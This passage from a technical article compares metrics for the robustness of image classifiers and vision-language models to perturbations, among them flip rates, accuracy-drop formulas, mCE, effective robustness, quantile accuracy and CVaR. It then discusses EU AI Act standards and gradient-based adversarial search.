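GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by 1.4 points in accuracy, but Opus changed its answer on more than twice as many pictures. Some of these flips may be unrelated to exposure. Jung and colleagues switched off random sampling only where the model allowed it, and a model that samples its words can give different answers for the same picture. With 15 draws, even a little randomness makes at least one flip more likely. Asking about the unaltered picture 15 times would measure how often sampling alone changes the answer.

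In this comparison, the more accurate models flip less. Wani and colleagues did not find this pattern within model families. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate on SEEDBench than Gemma-3-4B (53% vs. 47%), but it also had a higher any-flip rate (67% vs. 47%).

### The least similar pair of embeddings

A flip is all or nothing, so a prediction that barely survives counts the same as one that was never in doubt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measure how far the embedding moves instead. Their metric takes the original and all variants of an image, finds the two least similar embeddings, and converts their similarity into a score:

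R = (1 − lowest cosine similarity between any two embeddings) / 2.

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. R is therefore 0 if all versions have the same embedding and 1 if two of them are exact opposites. Like the any-flip rate, R depends on the worst case for each image, so adding variants can raise it but not lower it. Because R compares every pair, it also detects when two variants have moved away from the original in different directions.

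The metric's weakness is that it uses only two embeddings. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle are as spread out as three can be, but their lowest similarity is −0.5 and R is only 0.75. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a second metric, DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. It is 1 in this example.

The number of variants matters here too. For CLIP under JPEG compression, DivergenceRadius kept rising with the number of random compression levels, up to about 20. Five evenly spaced levels gave nearly the same value because they always include both ends of the range.

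Neither metric uses labels, but both are related to accuracy. In tests with nine kinds of alteration, accuracy on altered ImageNet photos fell roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius rose. The ranking of models by radius depends on the kind of alteration. DINOv2 has a smaller radius than a CLIP model of the same size under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but a larger one under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108).

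A network that gives every image the same embedding would score a perfect 0 on both metrics. Liu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained CLIP to keep the embeddings of altered images close to those of the originals. With that goal alone, the network became more stable but less accurate. When training also kept the embeddings of unaltered images near their old values, the network still became more stable, and its accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

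## How the size of an accuracy drop is calculated

After scoring a classifier on altered images, strictly or leniently, a tester has to choose how to compare that score with clean accuracy. Testers usually subtract that score from clean accuracy, but several other formulas are in common use, and they can rank the same models differently.

### Three formulas, three rankings

Let a be clean accuracy and b accuracy under perturbation.

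- The absolute drop is a − b, in percentage points.
- The relative drop is (a − b)/a, the share of its clean accuracy that the model loses.
- The growth in error is (1 − b)/(1 − a), the factor by which the error rate rises.

The table applies them to three models that Shankar and colleagues tested on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust video clips. Here a is accuracy on the anchor frames and b is pm-10 accuracy.

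| Model | Accuracy, % | Absolute drop, points | Relative drop | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 → 52.5 | 15.0 | 22.2% | 1.46 times |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | 84.8 → 70.2 | 14.6 | 17.2% | 1.96 times |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3 → 40.8 | 13.5 | 24.9% | 1.30 times |

The adversarially trained model has the smallest absolute drop but the largest relative drop. ResNet-152 has the smallest relative drop, but its error rate grows the most of the three, almost doubling.

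This happens because the formulas divide by different quantities. ResNet-152 starts with an error rate of 15.2%, so another 14.6 points nearly double it. ResNeXt-101 starts at 45.7%, so its error rate could reach at most 2.2 times that, even if it failed every clip. The relative drop favours accurate models because the same number of points is a smaller share of a higher accuracy. The absolute drop can make poor models look robust, since a model with 10% accuracy can lose at most ten points.

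With 1,109 clips, each absolute drop has a 95% margin of error of about two points, so the three drops are practically equal. In the other two columns, the gap between ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101 is much too large to be due to chance.

The paper's main table lists the adversarially trained model's accuracy drop as 12.4 points, but the accuracies beside it differ by 13.5, which is also the figure in the appendix. Using 12.4 instead would not change the order in any column.

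Some tests use both absolute and relative drops. Saxena and colleagues report absolute drops but count an alteration as a severe failure if the drop exceeds a tenth of clean accuracy. A drop of six percentage points is therefore severe for a model with 50% clean accuracy but not for one with 88%.

### Accuracy on the images the model got right

Conditional accuracy, which Gu and colleagues used for video frames, leaves out the images that the model gets wrong before any change. A model can pass a pm-k clip only if it gets the anchor right, so conditional accuracy for pm-k is b/a. This is one minus the relative drop, so it adds no new information. ResNet-152 has a conditional accuracy of 82.8%.

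For a single variant, the relative drop can be much smaller than the loss measured by conditional accuracy, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in the relative drop but not in conditional accuracy. In the horizontal-shift test of Wani and colleagues, the relative drop is about 0.4%, but about 4% of the initially correct answers became wrong after the shift.

### Corruption error

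Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, because some types of image damage, or corruptions, are harder than others. AlexNet gets 81.9% of foggy photos wrong but only 56.5% of brightened ones. For each type of corruption, they add up the model's error rates at the five severity levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The average over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

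The relative mCE is the model's absolute drop divided by AlexNet's, where each drop is the error rate on corrupted images minus the error rate on clean images. Despite its name, it differs from the relative drop defined above.

The two scores can give opposite results, as they do for ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed photos. AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% on clean photos to 60.7% on compressed ones, and ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 47%. ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors than AlexNet on the compressed photos, so its corruption error is 77. But its error rate rises by about 23 percentage points, compared with 17 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is 132.

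| Network | Clean error, % | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Dividing by AlexNet's drop also gives the corruptions different weights. AlexNet's accuracy falls 45 points under Gaussian noise and 13 under changes in brightness, so in the relative mCE a point lost to brightness counts about three and a half times as much as a point lost to noise.

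Readers also have to check which formula a paper uses. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) leaves out the AlexNet normalization, so its mCE is a plain average error rate and its relative mCE is a plain average drop. By those formulas, ResNet-50 would have an mCE of about 61 instead of 76.7 and a relative mCE of about 37 instead of 105.0.

### Are more accurate models more robust?

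From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half while the relative mCE hardly changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely improved, and that mCE had improved mostly because the models were more accurate in general. Gu and colleagues, also in 2019, found that more accurate models were generally more robust. They attributed the disagreement to the formula, since the relative mCE compares total accuracies and their metric tracks individual images.

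The published corruption scores are detailed enough to test this explanation. Multiplying them back into error rates gives these approximate averages over the 15 corruptions:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on corrupted photos | 21% | 39% |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 37 points |
| Relative drop | 63% | 49% |
| Growth in error | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |

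On the same predictions, ResNet-50 is about as robust as AlexNet by the absolute drop, clearly more robust by the relative drop, and clearly less robust by the growth in error. Conditional accuracy would almost certainly favour ResNet-50 too. For AlexNet to score higher, ResNet-50 would have to correctly classify the damaged versions of more than 40% of the photos it misclassifies when clean.

The formula does not explain everything. Gu and colleagues used conditional accuracy throughout, but its link with clean accuracy still depended on the perturbation. The link was strong for small shifts, neighbouring video frames and changes in colour or brightness, but absent for noisier distortions, and noise and blur make up seven of the 15 corruptions in the other test. The choice of networks matters too. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 but does better on both corruption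 scores, and the larger ResNeXt-101 does better still. "Unrelated to accuracy" was a fair description of the networks up to ResNet, but the same paper already contained exceptions.

Taori and colleagues objected that conditional accuracy still rises with accuracy. If errors on two neighbouring frames were completely unrelated, a model with 90% accuracy would have 90% conditional accuracy and a model with 70% accuracy would have 70%, although neither would be better at handling the change between frames. Part of the link that Gu and colleagues found is therefore built into their measure.

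The same objection applies to their finding that robustness to colour changes is a good stand-in for robustness to video. Both rise with clean accuracy, so they rise together. After correcting for clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, though they used cleaner data and the stricter pm-10 metric. One network trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point on such images, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On video, however, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

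### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues give an example of two models, one falling from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses almost three times as many points. They wanted to know whether a model does better under perturbation than its clean accuracy would lead one to expect, and called the difference effective robustness:

ρ = b − β(a),

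where β(a) is the perturbed accuracy of a typical model with clean accuracy a.

They find β using only standard models, which are trained on ImageNet alone and without any method meant to improve robustness. They convert each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), fit a straight line that predicts perturbed accuracy from clean accuracy on this scale, and convert the prediction back to an accuracy. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a much larger change than going from 50% to 51%. They chose the logit because it gave the best linear fits.

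The full results of Shankar and colleagues include 32 ordinary ImageNet models, enough to fit such a line for ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It comes close to a simple rule: the odds of a right answer roughly halve between the anchor and the worst frame. For the three models compared earlier, the line gives:

| Model | Predicted pm-10 accuracy | Actual | Effective robustness, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.5% | +3 |
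| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | 72% | 70.2% | −2 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 36% | 40.8% | +5 |

ResNet-152, which has by far the highest accuracy on the worst frames, is the only model below the line. That result is uncertain because none of the 32 models gets more than 77.6% of the anchors right, so the prediction for ResNet-152 relies on extending the line well beyond the data.

A model can also score well on effective robustness while getting worse on both clean and perturbed images, provided its clean accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is a model's perturbed accuracy minus that of the same model without the robustness method. On these clips, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness, but their relative robustness was negative because of the 8.5-point loss mentioned earlier. An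 ordinary ResNeXt-101 passes 57.2% of the clips, about 16 points more than the adversarially trained one in the table, so someone choosing between them for video would take the ordinary network regardless of their effective robustness. Noisy Student, which is also highly accurate, has an effective robustness of +2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

### Which clean test set?

The most damaging criticism of effective robustness concerns the clean accuracy used to calculate it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reported high effective robustness for CLIP models, using ImageNet as the clean test. But ImageNet resembles the standard models' training data, not CLIP's.

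Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of clean test can change which models appear more robust. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and tested both on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photos with the same classes. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models did when the clean test was drawn from YFCC. A model does relatively badly on a clean test unlike its training data, which lowers its predicted score on ImageNet-V2 and makes its actual score look impressive.

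Shi and colleagues therefore use both clean tests and fit a plane instead of a line. Models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness with ImageNet alone and 0.00 with both tests. For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also predicts much better. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the typical prediction error for the models in the LAION comparison fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. A few fine-tuned CLIP models kept an advantage of almost five points, but Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the training data for these models.

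The method requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. It also relies on a regular relationship between clean and perturbed accuracy, which Shi and colleagues say can fail for corruptions, among other cases. Tests on altered copies of images partly avoid the problem, since the originals are the natural clean test, but the fitted line still depends on which models the tester includes.

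### Recent choices of formula and starting point

Researchers publishing in 2025 and 2026 had not settled on one formula. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) divides perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy so that the score depends less on clean accuracy, and warns that other protocols may lead to other conclusions. *Robust Onion* (2026) uses the same ratio for object detectors and calls it independent of absolute performance, yet finds that it rises linearly with accuracy. More accurate detectors may really be more robust, but dividing by clean accuracy evidently does not remove the link between the score and accuracy.

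Correcting for clean accuracy can overturn a conclusion about what makes models robust. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on gradually increasing changes to the image, found that larger models had smaller accuracy drops. After controlling for clean accuracy, it attributed this advantage to higher clean accuracy rather than to the number of parameters.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) counts how many places a model gains or loses in the ranking when noise is added, instead of using accuracies. This avoids having to choose what to divide by, but the result depends on which other models are compared, and the model ranked first on clean images cannot gain any places. The three video models above keep the same order on the anchors and the worst frames, so all three would score zero on this measure.

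The drop can also be measured from a baseline other than clean accuracy. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) subtracts accuracy on the hardest pairing from average accuracy over random pairings. This separates the effect of picking the worst case from the effect of altering the images at all. The same method changes which dataset looks worst in the rotation and shift results of Engstrom and colleagues. The grid lowers accuracy by 90 points for the standard CIFAR-10 model and 73 for the MNIST model when measured from clean accuracy, but by 58 and 68 points when measured from accuracy on random variants.

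A similar reversal appears in the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. In the test that limits the change to each pixel, the average loss against the best ordinary model on each dataset was 17.9 points on ImageNet and 12.0 on CIFAR-10. Against the median ordinary model, it was 9.5 points on ImageNet and 11.4 on CIFAR-10. The order reverses because the best ordinary model is more than eight points ahead of the median on ImageNet but less than one point ahead on CIFAR-10. The fairest estimate of the loss due to the training itself comes from comparison with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, which gives 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10.

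## Metrics that tolerate a few failures

No matter how a tester calculates the drop, a strict score treats one failure in ten million variants the same as one in ten, while a few disastrous variants barely change an average. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) write that the robustness people want from a classifier very likely lies between the two. Researchers have proposed several metrics for this middle ground. Quantile accuracy ignores a fixed share of failures, conditional value at risk averages over only the worst variants, and the q-norm averages over all variants but gives the bad ones more weight.

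### The case against counting every failure

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that when a classifier must withstand worst-case perturbations, a few rare ones cause most of its loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

They prove this for a simple problem with two classes of points in d dimensions, each class normally distributed around its own centre. A perturbation can move a point up to a fixed distance in any direction. If a linear classifier has to withstand every perturbation, the gap between its lowest possible failure rate and the lowest possible error rate on unaltered points does not shrink as d grows. If it may fail on some fixed fraction of the perturbations, however small, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

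This is because only movement towards the other class does harm, and in many dimensions a random perturbation goes almost entirely in other directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random perturbation typically moves it in any one direction by only about 1/55 of the perturbation's length. Harmful perturbations still exist, and someone who searches can find them.

Rice and colleagues add that the worst case is sometimes meaningless. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so some possible draw would turn a picture into any other picture, and every classifier's worst-case score would be zero.

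Both arguments depend on failures being rare, but they often aren't for rotations and shifts, which involve only three numbers. Roughly a tenth of the MNIST digits in the rotation tests failed on at least a fifth of the grid, so they would also fail under a metric that allows one failure in a hundred.

### Quantile accuracy

Robey and colleagues choose a tolerance ρ and count an image as a failure only if its failure probability p is higher than ρ:

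ProbAcc(ρ) = share of images with p ≤ ρ.

At ρ = 0.01, an image counts as correct if the classifier gets at least 99% of its random variants right. At ρ = 0, the score is the limit of worst-of-k accuracy as k grows.

Quantile accuracy can be higher than average-case accuracy, but a strict score cannot. For example, if a classifier fails on 1% of the variants of every image, its average-case accuracy is 99% and its ProbAcc(0.01) is 100%.

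Testers have to estimate p, the probability that the classifier mislabels a random variant of an image, from a sample. Robey and colleagues draw 100 variants per image, so ProbAcc(0.01) allows one error where worst-of-100 allows none. The chance that an image passes is (1 − p)^100 for worst-of-100 and (1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 for ProbAcc(0.01).

| Failure probability p | Passes worst-of-100 | Passes ProbAcc(0.01) on 100 draws |
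|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.5% | 60.6% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 73.6% |
| 2% | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.7% |

Allowing one error makes images with p around 1% pass twice as often. But 100 draws are too few to apply the tolerance accurately. An image with p = 2%, twice the limit, still passes 40% of the time, and one at the limit fails 26% of the time.

More draws solve this problem for quantile accuracy. With 1,000 draws and ten allowed errors, an image with p = 2% passes about 1% of the time. As the number of draws increases, the score approaches the true share of images within the tolerance, whereas worst-of-k accuracy keeps falling as k grows. Two quantile scores with the same ρ are therefore comparable even if they use different numbers of draws, provided both numbers are large.

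The metric also depends only on whether p exceeds the tolerance, so an image with p = 0.9% counts the same as one that never fails, and an image with p = 1.1% counts the same as one that always fails.

### Conditional value at risk and the q-norm

The other two metrics use the loss instead of counting errors. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance, where it measures the average loss on an investment in the worst cases. For a classifier, it is the mean loss over the worst fraction β of an image's variants. It can also be written as

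CVaR = minimum over α of [α + (average amount by which the loss exceeds α) / β],

where variants with a loss below α contribute zero to the average. This form is useful in training, because a program can find the best α by small steps instead of sorting all possible variants.

The q-norm of Rice and colleagues raises each loss to the power q, averages the results over random variants, and takes the q-th root:

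q-norm = (average of loss^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and the value approaches the worst loss.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 90% on 99 variants of a photo, for a loss of 0.1 on each. On the 100th variant, it gives the correct label a probability of less than 1%, for a loss of 5.

| Summary of the 100 losses | Value |
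|---|---|
| Average | 0.15 |
| Highest loss after dropping the worst 1% | 0.10 |
| 2-norm | 0.51 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.08 |
| 10-norm | 3.15 |
| Worst | 5.00 |

The second row shows the quantile approach, which ignores the bad variant. CVaR includes it but averages it with the four next-worst variants. If β were 1%, CVaR would be 5, because the worst 1% of 100 draws is a single draw. In general, CVaR over the worst 1/k of k draws is the highest of the k losses, so training on it is the same as the worst-of-k training of Engstrom and colleagues.

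Neither number can be read as a share of images. The loss has no upper limit, so one confidently wrong answer can outweigh many narrow mistakes. Scoring each variant as 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer removes these problems and makes the metrics easier to compare. For an image that fails on a fraction p of its variants, CVaR is then p/β, up to a maximum of 1, and the q-norm is p^(1/q). An image that fails once in a thousand variants gets a CVaR of 0.1 at β = 1%, but a 10-norm of 0.50. Even an image that fails once in a million has a 10-norm of 0.25, so the q-norm at q = 10 still gives rare failures substantial weight. Robey and colleagues object that the value of q has no clear relationship to how robust the classifier is, which makes it hard to choose. CVaR's tolerance, such as β = 1%, is much easier to explain.

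The q-norm is also hard to estimate at large q, because a few variants with high losses determine the result and random draws seldom include them. Rice and colleagues therefore draw variants one after another from a distribution that gradually changes from the ordinary noise distribution to one that strongly favours variants with high losses. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. In their tests on networks with standard, augmented and adversarial training, it was much more accurate than plain random sampling. They also found that networks that did well at one value of q did worse at another.

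### Three metrics, three rankings

Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10. The random noise was uniform and changed each pixel value independently by up to 8/255 of its range. The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient search that stays within the same limit. PGD training is adversarial training on the examples this search finds. Robey and colleagues' own method minimises CVaR, because quantile accuracy is hard to optimise directly and CVaR is never lower than the matching quantile of the loss.

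The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Average noise | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CVaR (Robey and colleagues) | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| q-norm (Rice and colleagues) | 85.07 | 84.41 | 79.50 | 77.96 | 74.76 | 3.24 |

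CVaR training does best on average noise, followed by standard training and then PGD training. On ProbAcc(0.01), PGD training overtakes standard training. Under attack, only PGD training works at all.

Whether standard or PGD training ranks higher depends on the tolerance ρ. Standard training leads by three points at ρ = 0.1 and by one point at 0.05, but trails by three at 0.01. The ranking changes because 5.0% of the images had between two and five errors in 100 draws for the standard model, compared with 0.6% for the PGD model. The PGD model is wrong about more images, but the ones it gets right seldom fail under noise. Worst-of-100, which the paper does not report, would probably widen the PGD model's lead.

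CVaR training has the highest score at ρ = 0.01. The paper reports a lead of more than six points over every other method, but the lead over DALE, an adversarial training method that scored 82.90%, is 5.65 points. The quantile score does not reveal that the CVaR model classifies almost nothing correctly under attack. At least 87.8% of the test images therefore pass the 99% test under random noise but fail when someone searches for a harmful change.

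On MNIST, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.3, ProbAcc(0.01) differs little between the methods. It is 96.66% for standard training, 98.34% for PGD and 98.54% for CVaR, while their accuracies under attack are 0.01%, 94.45% and 26.03%.

Training on the q-norm did worse than standard training on every noise metric in the table. Rice and colleagues had warned that their estimator needs many samples and careful tuning, which makes it less practical for training than for testing.

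### PRBench and the choice of denominator

In *PRBench*, the most extensive comparison since then, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets. They conclude that adversarial training usually gives better robustness to random noise than methods designed for that purpose, and suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. In an appendix, they explain that this suggestion is deliberately bold, applies to their own test conditions, and does not mean that the specialized methods are obsolete.

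The conclusion depends heavily on which images each paper counts. Robey and colleagues calculate ProbAcc over all test images, whereas Zhang and colleagues include only those that the model gets right before any change. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to about 8/255. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the model gets right both unaltered and on at least 99 of 100 variants.

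| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01), images first classified correctly | Same, as share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 85.9 |
| Standard | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 98.24 | 84.8 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 |

KL-PGD, a form of PGD training, searches for the changes that most alter the model's predicted probabilities. AT-PR searches for a wrong answer surrounded by the largest region of other wrong answers.

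PGD training leads CVaR training by more than five points among images that were initially classified correctly, but trails it by one point over all images. Counting all images also moves plain training on random noise from fourth place to first. That method takes three seconds per pass through the training data, the same as standard training, compared with 30 for PGD and 160 for AT-PR.

Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because a model that sticks to a wrong answer is "robustly wrong" and, they say, should earn no credit. But the formula of Robey and colleagues already gives it none, because it compares each prediction with the true label, so an image that the model always gets wrong has p = 1 and counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also cite another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero, which supports counting such images as zero.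 Excluding them rewards a model for failing on hard images, since it is then tested only on the easier ones. An adversarial method called ALP, with a clean accuracy of only 74.0%, scores eight points above standard training on the conditional metric but almost 13 points below it over all images.

The conditional score measures only how much the noise harms predictions that were correct without it. It shouldn't be the basis for choosing a model, and it can't be compared directly with the attack scores in the same benchmark, which cover all images.

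The case for adversarial training is much better under stronger noise. When each pixel can change by up to 0.12 of its range, about four times as much as in training, the standard model correctly classifies 47% of the variants of images it initially got right, compared with 95% for PGD. As shares of all images, these figures are 45% and 80%. Random-noise training reaches 66%. The advantage of adversarial training therefore depends partly on how much stronger the noise is in use than in training.

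The result also depends on the network. For ViT-Large, a large pretrained network, conditional ProbAcc(0.01) is 96.34% with standard training and 98.46% with PGD training. Over all images, the scores are 94.9% and 86.5%, so standard training does clearly better at the smaller noise level.

The CVaR result may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues trained the model. Their version has a clean accuracy four points lower than the original paper's, and it scores 41.79% under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 0.71% for the original. The two models can hardly be treated as the same method, although Zhang's also drops to zero under stronger attacks.

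### When a rare failure should count

If noise is accidental and the classifier sees each object once, the expected number of errors depends only on the average failure probability, so a strict score doesn't improve the estimate. A million photos with an average failure probability of 0.1% produce about a thousand errors, whether the risk is spread evenly across the photos or concentrated in a small fraction of them.

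The tolerance needs to be tighter when a classifier sees the same object many times and a single failure is enough to cause harm. An image with a p of 0.5% passes ProbAcc(0.01) on 100 draws 91% of the time, but over 1,000 independent views the classifier will almost certainly fail at least once. The tester should therefore set the tolerance from the number of views. For 1,000 views and an acceptable risk of 5% per object, p must be no higher than about 0.005%, and confirming that for one image takes roughly 58,000 draws without a failure. With a tolerance this small, quantile accuracy is almost a strict metric. The tolerance can be looser if the views resemble each other, as neighbouring video frames do, or if the system takes a majority vote.

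The value of p matters against an attacker only if the attacker has to guess. An attacker who submits k random variants and needs the classifier to fail on at least one succeeds as often as worst-of-k predicts. An attacker who can search for failures succeeds far more often, as the results for CVaR training show, so a tolerance of 1% has no practical meaning in that case.

Even for accidental noise, the tester has to know what kind to expect. Zhang and colleagues tested their standard ResNet-18 with three noise distributions at the same nominal size of 0.1. On the images it classified correctly without noise, its average accuracy was 62% under uniform noise, 44% under Gaussian noise and 43% under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. The PGD model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of risk for testers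 who do not know the distribution.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify which of these metrics to use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act gives no parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds for this requirement and leaves the details to technical standards.

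When they wrote, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a general overview of methods for neural networks. By their account, it defines robustness as keeping up performance under any circumstances, which sounds like a worst-case requirement. But its statistical methods require only that performance not fall too far below its level on an unaltered test set. An average could meet that requirement, so a company could cite the standard to support either a strict or a lenient score.

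Tamponi and colleagues compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against six kinds of deliberate attack, while the tuberculosis system was trained on Chinese X-rays and tested on American ones. Each test suited its purpose, and neither could replace the other. The paper therefore proposes general standards supplemented by field-specific ones, rather than one metric for everything, along with a shared collection of test methods that companies and standards bodies keep up to date.

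The authors expected the main European standards by early 2026, but the one on robustness is still in preparation. Plans published by DIN, Germany's standards body, include an *AI trustworthiness framework* project, begun in May 2025, that treats accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of a planned European standard. A separate DIN project, Part 5, covers robustness alone. It began on 4 August 2026, and DIN lists no draft for it. The first finished standard written for the Act, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It concerns how companies organise their work, so they still choose their own robustness metric for now.

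The standards bodies are handling deliberate attacks separately. A draft cybersecurity standard that DIN lists for June 2026 covers inputs designed to make a model fail. If the two standards stay separate, a company might meet the robustness standard with a metric that allows rare failures and still have to search for those failures under the cybersecurity standard.

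## Searching for the worst perturbation instead of sampling

When a perturbation had only three parameters, an angle and two shifts, ten random draws exposed more failures than a gradient search did. For noise on individual pixels, gradient search exposes more. A few hundred settings cover the range of small rotations and shifts fairly well, but noise can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image separately. Even a grid with only two values for each number would have so many settings that their count would be 925 digits long. Harmful settings can be extremely rare in that grid, so a tester has to search for them.

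### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and the classifier divides this space into regions with different labels. Suppose the boundary of the correct region is flat near a certain photo, and random noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. As in the two-class problem of Robey and colleagues, only movement straight towards the boundary affects the label, and the noise in that direction also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are.

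If the boundary is 4σ away, a random draw crosses it about 3 times in 100,000. Ten draws all miss it 99.97% of the time, and a tester needs about 22,000 draws for an even chance of seeing at least one failure. But the typical length of the noise is σ√3,072, or about 55σ, so a change aimed straight at the boundary reaches it with about one fourteenth of that length. If every photo in a test set were like this one, worst-of-10 accuracy would be 99.97%, but accuracy under the worst change as long as typical noise would be zero.

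With only three numbers, ten draws almost always find a boundary at the same relative distance:

| | 3 numbers | 3,072 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the noise | 1.7σ | 55σ |
| Distance to the boundary, 1/14 of that length | 0.125σ | 4σ |
| One random draw crosses it | 45% | 0.003% |
| At least one of ten draws crosses it | 99.7% | 0.03% |

Real rotations don't follow a normal distribution and their failure regions are irregular, but the number of parameters has the same effect.

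Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a general version for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat everywhere. They compared the length of the smallest change that alters a prediction with the greatest length at which random noise alters it with probability at most ε. In d dimensions, the second length is at least √d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) times the first, which is about 15 times for ε = 1% and d = 2,500.

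They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, after scaling every image to a length of 1. The smallest change that altered a prediction had an average length of 0.08, but random noise had to reach a length of 0.97 to alter 1% of predictions. The ratio of these lengths, about 12, matches the flat-boundary calculation for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The average distance from a digit to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72. Random noise longer than this altered almost no predictions, even though a directed change one ninth as long was enough to alter one. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10.

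The same geometry helps explain how a network that Robey and colleagues trained on CVaR could withstand random noise on most images but almost no directed attacks.

### Adversarial accuracy and how testers estimate it

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a search finds no harmful perturbation within a size limit. Researchers measure size in several ways, here with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

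- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the whole change, with a usual limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. A limit of 12 lets 12 of the 3,072 numbers go all the way from 0 to 1.

Gradient search works here as it did for rotations and shifts, except that if a step exceeds the size limit, the search moves back to the nearest allowed point. A run takes perhaps 100 steps. Because a run can get stuck, the tester may restart from other random points and count the image as a failure if any run causes a misclassification. Restarts resemble the draws in worst-of-k, except that each draw is followed by a gradient search.

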